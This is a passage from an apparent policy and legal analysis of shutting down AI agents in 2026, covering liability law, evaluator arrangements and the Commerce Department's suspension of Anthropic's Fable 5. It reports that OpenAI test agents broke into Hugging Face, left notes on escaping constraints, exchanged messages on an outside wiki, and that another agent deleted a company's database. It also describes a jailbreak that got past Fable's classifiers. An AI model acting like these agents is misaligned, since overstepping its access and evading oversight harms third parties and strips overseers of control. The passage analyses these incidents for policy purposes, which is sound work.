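Free access to OpenAI's models created a less obvious dependence. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators searched them with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the attack. It missed several cases of tampering, most likely because they were complicated, and nothing suggests it did so deliberately. Another developer's model would still have been a useful check, if OpenAI had been willing to let a competitor's system process the transcripts.

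### Assessors who stay

Anthropic and OpenAI have since offered outside assessors a more lasting arrangement. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's reports. Its other evaluators see less and have weaker rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

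Anthropic's terms look stronger for METR, mainly because broad access makes it harder to steer an investigator away from an embarrassing period. OpenAI's terms spread the work among more organisations, so a single friendly or overstretched assessor matters less. Much will depend on who decides what counts as "narrow" or "confidential". If the company decides, an assessor may be free to publish a conclusion but not the evidence needed to persuade anyone.

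Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. But bank examiners are backed by a regulator's legal powers, and a bank can't remove them for writing a harsh report. METR is at both companies by agreement. Access on this scale also gives METR more to lose, so the worry in its footnote could grow as the relationship deepens.

An assessor working inside the company could still speed up a shutdown. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack arrived more than two weeks after it had ended and published their findings on August 26. A resident assessor might have seen the alert on June 27, when OpenAI's responders let the test continue. But the assessor would have needed permission to warn people outside the company immediately, because a report published weeks later would not have stopped the agents.

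### Which remedies would help?

Paying investigators from a common fund is the easiest part of the Gujarat scheme to copy. Developers could pay in according to their size, and the fund would set investigators' fees high enough to cover computing as well as salaries. This would help most with commercial responders and evaluators. It would have changed less for METR, which had already refused payment and still had to consider whether companies would cooperate next time.

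Random assignment addresses that concern more directly, because a developer could not choose a gentler investigator after a critical report. But enough investigators would be hard to find. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, whereas OpenAI named four assessors with different specialities, and one of them also works inside Anthropic. A lottery among so few would often select someone with a conflict of interest or the wrong skills. An urgent incident would also leave no time for a lottery, so the fund would need a rota of responders who already have contracts and security clearance.

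The assignment would also have to be compulsory. If developers could decline an investigator or hide the incident, random selection might make them less willing to ask for help.

Back-checks may suit AI better than lotteries do. A second team could use the original logs to re-examine a random sample of the alerts a developer had dismissed. This would take far fewer people than a full investigation, and staff would have a reason to be more careful if they knew someone might review their decisions. The Gujarat back-checkers could never audit the plants in the study themselves, so they could not win business by being lenient. Back-checks for AI would need a similar separation, and would raise the question of who accredits the teams.

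The phishing studies most strongly support a duty to share data. After the July attack, Hugging Face and OpenAI each held part of the evidence and connected it only when they compared what they had. The duty could require responders to report stolen credentials, attacking addresses and suspect accounts to a common exchange within hours, whether or not the victim was their client.

Olson's objection applies here too, since a responder that spends heavily on detection will resent giving the results to competitors. The duty could require responders to share what they found but not how they found it, and the common fund could pay for useful reports. Sharing also has a danger that Olson didn't raise, which is that a mistaken entry could lead several hosts to suspend a harmless agent at once. Antivirus companies check each other's samples before acting on them, and hosts should do the same with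 accusations against an agent unless the harm is too urgent for them to wait.

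## Who answers for a wrongful shutdown, or for a failure to shut down?

Often nobody is held responsible for either. If a host wrongly suspends a customer's agent, the contract usually limits what the customer can recover. If a company leaves a rogue agent running, prosecutors may be unable to show that anyone there intended a break-in. Civil claims are easier to bring, but courts have ruled on very few involving AI agents, and victims may have business reasons not to sue.

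### What private companies may lawfully do

A company may switch off its own models and machines, subject to its commitments to customers. Almost everyone who stopped an agent in 2026 was acting on their own systems. A host or developer may also suspend a customer if the contract allows it, and standard cloud contracts usually allow this for a suspected security risk, often without warning. A hired responder has only the client's rights, so a victim can let one onto its own servers but not onto the attacker's. Acting on the attacker's servers requires their owner's consent or a court order like the ones Microsoft obtained against botnets.

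The owner of a website can also tell an agent's operator to keep out. Perplexity's Comet browser shopped on Amazon for customers who had given it their passwords. *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), an advisory from the law firm Alston & Bird, describes how Amazon revoked permission, alleged that the visits continued and won a preliminary injunction. The court thought Amazon was likely to succeed on some of its claims even though the customers had consented. The injunction was on hold in July 2026 while Perplexity appealed.

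If that reasoning holds up, a victim can start by simply sending the operator a clear notice, after which the operator can hardly claim not to know that its agent is unwelcome. But the victim must first know who the operator is, and Hugging Face did not find that out until a week after it had expelled the agents.

### Breaking in to stop an agent

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US hacking law, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. It is also a crime to intentionally cause damage without authorisation by sending a command, and the act defines damage to include making a program or system unavailable. Someone who entered a stranger's server to find and stop an agent could easily commit both offences.

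Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has a similar effect. Section 1 covers unauthorised access, and section 3 covers unauthorised acts done with intent to impair a computer's operation, or with recklessness about impairing it. The maximum sentence under section 3 is ten years.

Neither act has an exception for self-defence. A responder could argue necessity, meaning that the break-in prevented something worse, but relying on this defence would be very risky because courts accept it reluctantly. The CFAA does exempt lawfully authorised work by law enforcement agencies. The FBI could therefore send its stop command to hijacked routers under a court's authority, while a private company that sent the same command would probably have committed a crime.

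### The case for hacking back

US Representative Tom Graves introduced the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act in 2017 and again in 2019, but it never became law. The bill would have given victims of a persistent intrusion a defence to criminal charges for entering the attacker's computer to identify the attacker, disrupt the continuing attack or monitor what the attacker was doing. Victims would have had to notify the FBI first, and anyone they harmed could still have sued them.

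Supporters argued that police can investigate only a small share of computer crime and that the victim is usually the first to see an attack. Both points apply more strongly to AI agents, which work through nights and weekends and can do a lot of damage before an official reads the complaint.

The main objection is that attackers usually route attacks through computers they have hijacked, so a victim who strikes back may hit another victim. An amateur counterattack can also destroy evidence or spoil a police operation. A US legal defence would not protect an American responder from prosecution in Germany if the server turned out to be there.

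The bill tried to deal with hijacked machines by forbidding intrusive access to an "intermediary" computer, one that the attacker used but did not own or control. This rule would have made the bill mostly useless in the July attack, because Hugging Face would still have been forbidden to break into the Modal customer's sandbox that the agents were using. OpenAI's own clusters were behind the sandbox, and even OpenAI needed ten days to stop everything there, so an outsider who broke in would probably have made things worse.

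Hacking back is more useful against an agent on a known machine whose owner and host both ignore complaints. A reachable, willing host can shut the agent down lawfully and with less guesswork. I think that leaves too few cases to justify a general exception for hacking back, though it doesn't rule out a narrow one for licensed firms.

### A suspended customer's remedies

If the police seize a business's computers, the business can invoke the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches and seizures, and the right to due process. It can't invoke either against a cloud company that suspends its account, because these limits bind only the government. The Supreme Court took this view in *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921), when it let prosecutors use papers that private individuals had stolen from a man, because no official had taken part in the theft.

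The customer therefore has to rely on the contract. Cloud contracts commonly exclude lost profits and cap the host's liability at about a year's fees, which may be a tiny fraction of the loss. Some courts won't enforce these limits if the host was grossly negligent, and English law requires many standard-form exclusions to be reasonable. But suing for damages later does little for a customer who needs its agent restored the same day.

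Amazon's cloud business suspended the social network Parler in January 2021 over violent posts. Parler sued the next day to get its service back quickly. Ten days later, a federal judge refused to order this, noting that Parler had not denied breaking the contract's rules. The suspension may well have been justified, but the case shows how much a broad suspension clause helps the host, because the customer has to argue about its own breach before anyone considers whether the suspension was proportionate.

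European customers have somewhat more protection. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosts to give reasons when they suspend a customer over illegal content or a breach of their terms. This requirement may not cover an agent suspended for what it does rather than for material it stores.

A company that seeks a court-ordered takedown through a temporary restraining order in a US federal court must normally put up security, which can compensate a party if the order turns out to be wrong. No-IP could have claimed because it was a defendant in Microsoft's case, but its 1.8 million innocent customers could not because they were not parties. Businesses that depend on an AI model would face the same problem if a court issued an order against the model.

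### When a company acts for the state

Courts sometimes treat a private company's actions as the government's, because otherwise a government could avoid constitutional limits by asking companies to do its work. In search cases, they look at how far officials encouraged or took part in the search, and whether the company was pursuing its own interests or helping the police. A host that suspends an AI agent after an FBI tip, to protect its own network, would probably remain a private actor. If the FBI told the host exactly what to shut off and threatened consequences for refusing, the customer would have a much better argument that the host acted for the government.

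A law that encourages private companies to act can be enough to make their actions count as government action. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests that federal rules allowed private railways to carry out but did not require, because the government had removed legal obstacles to testing and made clear that it wanted the results. A statute that urged hosts to suspend suspicious agents, and gave them immunity for doing so, might have a similar effect and make the system partly public, even if lawmakers wanted it to be purely private.

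Companies that go to court for a takedown may also be subject to these limits. In *Lugar v. Edmondson Oil* (1982), a creditor used a state procedure to have a sheriff freeze a debtor's property before any hearing. The Supreme Court treated the creditor as a state actor, which let the debtor challenge the procedure as a denial of due process. An *ex parte* takedown closely resembles this procedure, but the ruling concerned defects in the procedure itself and is less helpful to someone who claims only that a company misused the procedure.

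Winning this argument may not bring the customer any money. The Supreme Court held in 2001 that people generally cannot claim damages from a private corporation for constitutional violations it commits while working for the federal government. A customer might get an order ending the suspension, but would have to seek compensation under ordinary contract or negligence law. Appeals against a direct government order are a separate matter.

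### Leaving a rogue agent running

Hacking law is poorly suited to cases where a company fails to stop its own agent. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that reports on the July attack on Hugging Face would read like a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". But in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Zweifel-Keegan says Ohm was mainly warning that hacking laws are poorly equipped to deal with agents. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) requires intent, and nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

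Johnson reports in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026) that Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, would not consider a CFAA charge under the present statute. Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, disagrees about repeat incidents. Kajunju thinks the first company could say it didn't know its agents might do this, but the excuse no longer works after several such attacks.

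Alston & Bird's analysis also ties responsibility to knowledge. A user who tells an agent to break into a system is clearly responsible, just as if the user had run ordinary hacking software. If the instructions were vague, responsibility depends on whether the user could foresee the break-in. The hardest case is when an agent does something its developer and operator could not reasonably have expected, though a prosecutor could still point to ignored warnings or disabled safeguards. A company also can't protect itself by deliberately avoiding the facts, which lawyers call wilful blindness.

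OpenAI had turned off safeguards and let the test continue after the June 27 alert. That is good evidence of carelessness, but it doesn't show that anyone knew the agents would break into another company two weeks later. I doubt that a criminal court would treat knowing that agents sometimes misbehave as equivalent to knowing about a particular intrusion. After the July 19 alert, ignorance would have been a much weaker excuse for anything the agents did to outsiders.

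Federal investigators seem cautious too. ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026) reports that FBI Director Kash Patel suggested focusing on people who build models in order to commit crimes. That would leave out every developer in the July and August disclosures.

### Negligence and AB 316

A negligence claim doesn't require intent. The victim must show that the company owed it a duty of care, that the company was careless and that this caused the loss. The difficulty of showing a duty depends on how close the company was to the agent:

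| Company | Likely position if it fails to stop an agent |
|---|---|
| Developer running its own agent | Clearest duty, since it controls the model, the task and the machines |
| Deployer | Similar duty for an agent it configured, though it may blame a defect in the model |
| Developer that only supplies the model | Weaker duty, stronger if it knew of the danger and could cut off access |
| Host | Usually no duty to police its customers, with a better argument for one after a specific warning |

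US courts are also reluctant to award negligence damages for financial losses that involve no injury or property damage. A hospital patient hurt by an AI agent would have a conventional claim, but a business that only lost a week's sales might not.

Under California's AB 316, passed in 2025, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They may still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or blame somebody else. The law added section 1714.46 to the California Civil Code and, according to the law firm Baker Botts, took effect on January 1, 2026.

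The change is narrower than it sounds. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* explains that California already held people responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care. Victims must still prove carelessness under AB 316. Although a developer can no longer argue that the agent acted by itself, it can still argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent did, and this may protect it almost as well the first time an agent does something new. A host also probably doesn't "use" an AI system merely by renting out the computer it runs on.

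Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI on September 29, relying on AB 316. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the complaint accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems, or causing others to access them, without permission. LASST wants an injunction rather than damages, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). The injunction would bar OpenAI and its agents from entering third parties' computers without permission. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

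AB 316 takes away a defence but does not prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly", so LASST must rely heavily on the warnings from May and June to show that. The section also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", which is a problem for LASST because the agents attacked Hugging Face.

Hugging Face did not sue. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, points out that it instead partnered with OpenAI to repair the damage, which made commercial sense for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. Hugging Face may have recovered its losses privately. But if the most likely victims of AI developers are also their partners and customers, private lawsuits won't do much to make developers stop their agents sooner.

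### The FTC and the states

Public agencies can act without waiting for the victim to do so. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, rejects the idea that an agent's autonomy excuses the company behind it. At a Reuters event on September 25, he compared agents to tools and said that nobody asks what to do about a tool that did what it was told. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports his further claim that when companies had said a system escaped human control, the audit trails showed it following instructions.

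That claim doesn't describe the July attack well. OpenAI told its agents to break into test software, and they broke into a real company instead. Brinsa cites another complicating case, the agent that deleted PocketOS's database. It broke written safety rules but used access that people had left available to it. Ferguson's argument would be stronger if it focused on what companies allow agents to do, since a company chooses an agent's permissions even if it doesn't choose each action.

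Ferguson's position is also narrower than it first appears. As an FTC commissioner in 2024, he opposed the agency's case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. He argued that a company should be liable for customers' misuse of its product only if it knew, or had reason to know, that they would misuse it. Brinsa adds that Ferguson's recent remarks are not yet law, and no court has endorsed them.

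In mid-October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) cites an Axios report that the agency wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Zweifel-Keegan reports that the wider investigation also covers METR. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general ban, but it can obtain an order that governs the company's future conduct and seek penalties if the company breaks it. Such an order could require a developer to pause agents after certain alerts, which would create a shutdown duty for that company without a new statute.

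State officials reacted sooner. In early August, 15 state attorneys general, led by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), wrote to OpenAI that it had been "on notice of the risks". They cited reports that agents had left notes on how to escape OpenAI's constraints and that monitoring had been disconnected in earlier tests. They asked OpenAI to preserve its records and stop running cybersecurity tests of that type until it could show it could do so safely. The attorneys general threatened action, but their letter was not a court order, and OpenAI had blocked new runs of ExploitGym two weeks earlier.

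On August 24, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena to find out whether OpenAI had violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer laws. *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) contains 16 requests, including requests for all material on how OpenAI discovered the attack, the name of every employee who raised concerns about the safety of model testing, and documents showing what losses anyone suffered.

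Consumer law may fit the case poorly, because the agents attacked a technology company during an internal test and Alabama has not said which consumers OpenAI deceived. The documents could still matter more than the legal theory, because evidence that staff had asked for the tests to stop would help prove negligence, and perhaps knowledge, in other cases.

### Should failing to stop an agent be an offence?

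Slabe proposes a new corporate crime to fill the gap in hacking law. Prosecutors would have to prove that a company had developed and deployed an AI system, including for internal use, and that the system caused harm above a set threshold. They would not have to prove that anyone intended the harm. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions.

The legal model is a British law that makes a large organisation guilty if someone acting for it commits fraud to benefit it, unless the organisation had reasonable procedures to prevent the fraud. Putting the burden of proof on the developer makes sense for AI because the developer holds the logs. It would also make the developer's handling of alerts central to the trial, which would give staff who wanted to end a suspicious run a stronger argument with their managers. But a defence of "reasonable precautions"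 means little until courts or regulators have settled what a careful developer does.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, would go further and make developers pay for the damage no matter how careful they were, as the law does for people who keep wild animals. Slabe has some sympathy for this approach to compensation but thinks a criminal conviction should require fault. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the September hearing, also favours broad liability and said there, "if you break it, you pay for it". Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley was preparing a bill to make technology firms liable for attacks by their agents.

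Strict liability suits a developer that runs its own agent, because the developer also bears the cost of stopping the agent. Extending strict liability to hosts would be much riskier, because a host can suspend an agent while someone else bears the cost.

### A hospital's scheduling agent

Suppose a software firm sells a hospital a scheduling service that uses an AI agent, which the firm runs on a rented cloud server. At 2 a.m. on a Saturday, a payroll company complains to the cloud host that the agent is using stolen passwords to enter its systems. The attached logs look plausible. The software firm isn't answering its phone, and the host doesn't know the account serves a hospital.

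The host suspends the agent, but the complaint turns out to be wrong because the payroll company had given the agent access months earlier and forgotten. By then the hospital has lost its operating schedule for the weekend and postponed 40 operations. If the suspension broke the contract, the software firm can claim at most $60,000, because it pays the host $5,000 a month and claims are capped at one year's fees. The hospital has no contract with the host and may be unable to recover purely financial losses in negligence. A patient whose condition worsened could sue and would not be bound by the cap, but the host would argue that it could not have foreseen the injury and that the hospital should have had a backup. Nobody has a constitutional claim unless officials brought about the suspension.

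Now suppose the host waits until Monday and the complaint was accurate. Over the weekend, the agent copies the payroll records of 30,000 people. The payroll company can sue the software firm for negligence, and in California the firm can't defend itself by arguing that the agent acted autonomously. The firm can still argue that it had no warning, since it never saw the complaint. The host had a warning and could have stopped the agent in minutes, which makes it the more natural target for a lawsuit. But the host's right to suspend a customer comes from its contract with the software firm, and a court might well decide that the host owed the payroll company no duty.

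Some invented figures show how these rules could affect the decision at 2 a.m. A mistaken suspension costs the hospital $1 million, and a mistaken delay costs the payroll company and its clients $2 million. A rogue agent would have to be removed from the hospital's systems anyway, so the interruption counts as a loss only if the agent is harmless. If everyone's losses count, the host should suspend the agent once the chance that it is rogue exceeds one in three, because a one-third chance of losing $2 million carries the same expected loss as a two-thirds chance of losing $1 million.

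| What the host must pay for | When suspending minimises its legal costs |
|---|---|
| Up to $60,000 for a mistaken suspension, nothing for a mistaken delay | Never |
| Up to $60,000 for a mistaken suspension, all losses from a mistaken delay | Above a 3% chance that the agent is rogue |
| All losses from either mistake | Above a 33% chance |

Real hosts also care about their reputation and their own networks, so they suspend customers even under the present rules. The figures still suggest that making hosts pay for every delay, while leaving the contractual cap in place, would lead them to cut off many harmless agents. Making them pay in full for both wrongful shutdowns and delays would, in theory, lead them to the right decision, but no host could price that risk without knowing what each customer's agent does.

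A more practical rule would make a host liable for ignoring specific, credible evidence, but not for a brief suspension if it keeps trying to reach the customer and promptly restores service after a mistake. Customers running critical services could register an emergency contact. The host in this case could also have left the agent connected to the hospital and blocked only its traffic to the payroll company, which would have done little harm if the complaint was wrong.

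## What can governments shut down now, and what happened when one did?

The US government can get a commercial model turned off within hours if the developer obeys, as happened with two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. It has no similarly quick way to stop an agent whose operator refuses or has lost control. The European Union has an explicit power to restrict or recall a model, and Chinese regulators can suspend a provider's service, but both rely on a company to carry out the order.

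### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. It put Fable, which had strong safeguards, on general sale and released Mythos, which had fewer, only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests resembling preparation for a cyberattack. A way of prompting a model that gets past such safeguards is called a jailbreak.

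Amazon researchers found a jailbreak within days. Amazon told senior administration officials about it on Thursday evening, according to *Lessons Being Learned with Fable* by keepingpacenews. Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter barred every foreign national from both models, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

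The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* explains why a cloud service can't easily comply with such a rule. Customers register with an email address and can disguise their location with a virtual private network. Even if Anthropic had been able to check passports, an American could still have forwarded a model's answers to anyone abroad.

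On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos for some US organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) gives the total as more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because officials could approve its users. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned to the public the next day.

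### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

The letter did not detail the security concern, and the government has made its case mainly through general remarks. Officials feared that hostile actors could jailbreak the models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the administration worried about military and intelligence agencies in China, Russia and elsewhere, and that the CIA's director compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons.

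Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It said the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a specific codebase and fix its flaws, and that this had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It added that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to every developer would stop almost all new releases.

Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), says that in one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability, which the company's first statement had not mentioned. But Anthropic reports that all eight other models it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, keeping Fable away from Chinese hackers would have denied them very little.

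These tests, which Anthropic ran itself, show that what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable was ordinary. They don't rule out that a more determined attacker could have used a similar method to reach the stronger abilities of the underlying model, which officials may also have been asking about. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of those abilities, but on June 12 officials had had the report for only about a day.

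The government's case in Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* is roughly that, if officials thought a jailbreak might give foreigners dangerous capabilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and settle the technical merits afterwards. This argument can justify a suspension over a weekend, but it weakens every day after that, because testing reduces the uncertainty while customers remain without the service. When a US federal court grants a temporary restraining order without notice to the other side, the order normally expires within 14 days unless the judge finds good reason to extend it. Commerce's order lasted 18 days, and no judge reviewed it.

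Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments. It wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and said this order met none of those criteria.

### What Anthropic agreed to

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out the terms in a letter that Reuters saw and Sobhan summarises. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick said the department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

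None of the reported terms concerns nationality. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* noted that it remained unclear what Anthropic had changed to keep foreign nationals out, and Fable went back on sale worldwide. Anthropic did change the safeguard, training a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. So Commerce used a rule about who may receive American technology to get a safety fix, probably because it had no safety rule to use.

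Anthropic also promised to give officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued existing work. An executive order of June 2 had left such early access voluntary, but it is hard to call Anthropic's promise entirely voluntary, because the government had just shut off the company's best product and could do so again.

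The dispute also showed that there is no agreed test for when a jailbreak is serious enough to justify a shutdown. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first measure. A common scale would have given both sides something specific to argue about on June 12. The companies drafting it have an obvious interest in a high threshold, but an official body could use the scale and set the threshold itself.

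### A power built for exports

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of technology as well as goods. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. The department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is-informed" letter, which takes effect at once and needs no public consultation, according to Lawfare. Wilful violations can bring prison sentences of up to 20 years, so a company that thinks the letter is unlawful still has good reason to comply while challenging it.

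Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says that Commerce regularly uses such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. Lawyers found the breadth of this letter unprecedented, because it covered every foreigner in the world and a product that had faced no export controls until then.

Before the letter's text was known, Just Security guessed that Commerce had relied on its power over exports that might help to build weapons of mass destruction. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that the letter instead cited a section on "emerging and foundational technologies". That section allows interim controls by letter, but on technologies identified through an interagency process. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control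 bureau, told a House committee in July that the order had gone through no interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). He could be right if an earlier interagency process had already identified this kind of model, but otherwise the order's legal basis was weak.

It is also unclear whether anything was exported. A Claude customer sends in text and gets text back, while the weights stay on the server. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether this counts as a "release" of the model, since Commerce's own bureau has said that potential access alone is not a release. The department might have argued that particular answers contained controlled technology, but its letter named the models, not their outputs. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as extending the law from transfers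 of technology to the use of a model.

Lawfare still considers the legal basis at least plausible on its face. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) doubted that the directive would survive a challenge from Anthropic, partly because Commerce's use of its authority was so ad hoc. But a challenge would have been difficult because the 2018 act exempts these decisions from the ordinary rules for reviewing agency decisions. Anthropic would have had to argue that Commerce had exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution. Commerce withdrew the controls before any court ruled on them, so the next developer to get such a letter won't know whether it is lawful either.

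### Was Anthropic singled out?

Anthropic was already in a dispute with another part of the government. In February the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply-chain risk", a designation meant for suppliers that might expose military systems to sabotage. Bove reports that the label followed Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

Courts split over the designation. In March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, provisionally blocked it, finding that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about the dispute. In April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. This is why Forecast International could describe the label as still in force in mid-June, in a piece that also mentioned "bad blood" between the people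 involved. Neither ruling concerned export controls, but Lin's shows that a judge, and not only the company, suspected a political motive.

Some of the evidence fits either explanation. Bove cites a Politico report that officials had asked Anthropic to pull Fable voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted. An official with a grudge might then send an order, but so would a sincerely worried regulator who had already tried asking. The original tip came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, although Amazon also sells its own models.

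The treatment of OpenAI suggests that the government's concern went beyond Anthropic. In late June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers because the government had asked it to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process wasn't "quite" the one OpenAI thought best. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI received a request rather than an order, but by then it had seen what might happen if it refused.

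The motive may never be settled. The larger problem is that the procedure gave outsiders no way to tell an honest order from a vindictive one. The same department decided that there was a danger, chose the remedy, judged whether the fix was good enough and kept the right to start again, all without publishing its evidence. Bove notes that Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, which made the possibility of another shutdown a powerful threat even if nobody voiced it.

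Some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to cut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to have its own AI. They also had a practical reason for concern, because the order made no exception for allied governments' testers, even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

### What the order would not have stopped

The worry about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was that people would misuse them. Nobody accused either model of doing anything its developer had not authorised, so neither was a rogue system. The case shows that a state can get a model turned off quickly when the developer is known, reachable, in control of the model and unwilling to break the law. This kind of shutdown is the third rung on the Brown University ladder of responses, and in this case it worked about as well as it could.

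The same letter would have done little to stop the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. Those agents were running inside OpenAI, so a licence requirement for foreign users would not have obliged American staff to end the test. Officials also need to know that something is wrong. While Fable was offline, OpenAI's agents were still exchanging messages on a German wiki, and on June 27 OpenAI's staff decided to let the ExploitGym run continue. The government could act against Fable because Amazon had contacted it, and there is no sign that anybody had alerted it to the wiki.

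### Why cutting the power would be slow

If a developer can't or won't stop an agent, the state has to go to whoever controls the machines it runs on. Colgan and colleagues conclude that the realistic route is through the courts. They also conclude that cutting the electricity is a weak backstop, which neither federal nor state officials could legally use quickly.

They identify five ways a shutdown order could fail, including difficulty finding the machines the agent is running on, on-site backup power, and uncertainty over which laws and institutions would apply. The backup problem is well established, since generators and batteries kept data centres running when two recent events cut their grid connections.

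The legal uncertainty comes from using laws that Congress wrote for other emergencies:

| Existing US power | What Congress wrote it for | Difficulty with a rogue agent |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Department emergency orders under the Federal Power Act | Keeping electricity flowing during shortages | Says nothing clear about disconnecting a customer because of what its computers are doing |
| Grid security orders, added in 2015 | Protecting the grid from cyberattacks and similar threats, once the president declares an emergency | Might cover an agent attacking the grid, but probably not one extorting money from hospitals |
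| Presidential control of communications under a 1934 act | War, or the threat of war | Untested as a way to disconnect a data centre from the internet |
| State rules on utility service | Unpaid bills, unsafe wiring and similar problems | A utility that disconnects a paying customer for another reason may be breaking its obligation to serve |

The July heatwave that Hale reported on shows the first of these difficulties in practice. The Energy Department wanted data centres to go off the grid but keep running, which would not help a government trying to stop the computers.

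Cutting a data centre's grid connection would add nothing to an order against its operator unless the police were also ready to enter the building. In the Brown team's example, a firm's agent has broken into hospitals from a rented corner of a data centre. Once investigators had traced the agent to the building, a judge could order the utility to cut the power, but the generators would start within seconds and the agent would keep running. The judge would therefore also have to order the data centre's operator to keep the generators off. An operator willing to obey that order would also obey one to switch off the firm's racks, which would spare the other tenants. If the operator refused, the data centre could probably run for a day or more on stored diesel.

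Every step also gives the agent time to copy itself elsewhere, as Heatmap News points out. Judges have issued emergency orders within hours in botnet cases, but prosecutors had often spent weeks preparing. Officials could shorten the wait by drafting applications in advance and keeping a current list of data-centre operators who can be reached at night. This requires no new law, but it would help only with sites officials already know about.

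### The EU's power to recall a model

The EU's AI Act explicitly grants the power that Commerce had to improvise. Under Article 93, the European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to comply with the act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026, about a month after Fable's return.

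| | Commerce's order of June 12 | A Commission order under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | None | Normally at least ten working days to respond, with an exception for urgent cases |
| Reasons | No specifics in the letter | Exact grounds |
| Who can raise the alarm | Anyone with access to officials, in this case Amazon | Among others, a panel of independent scientists |
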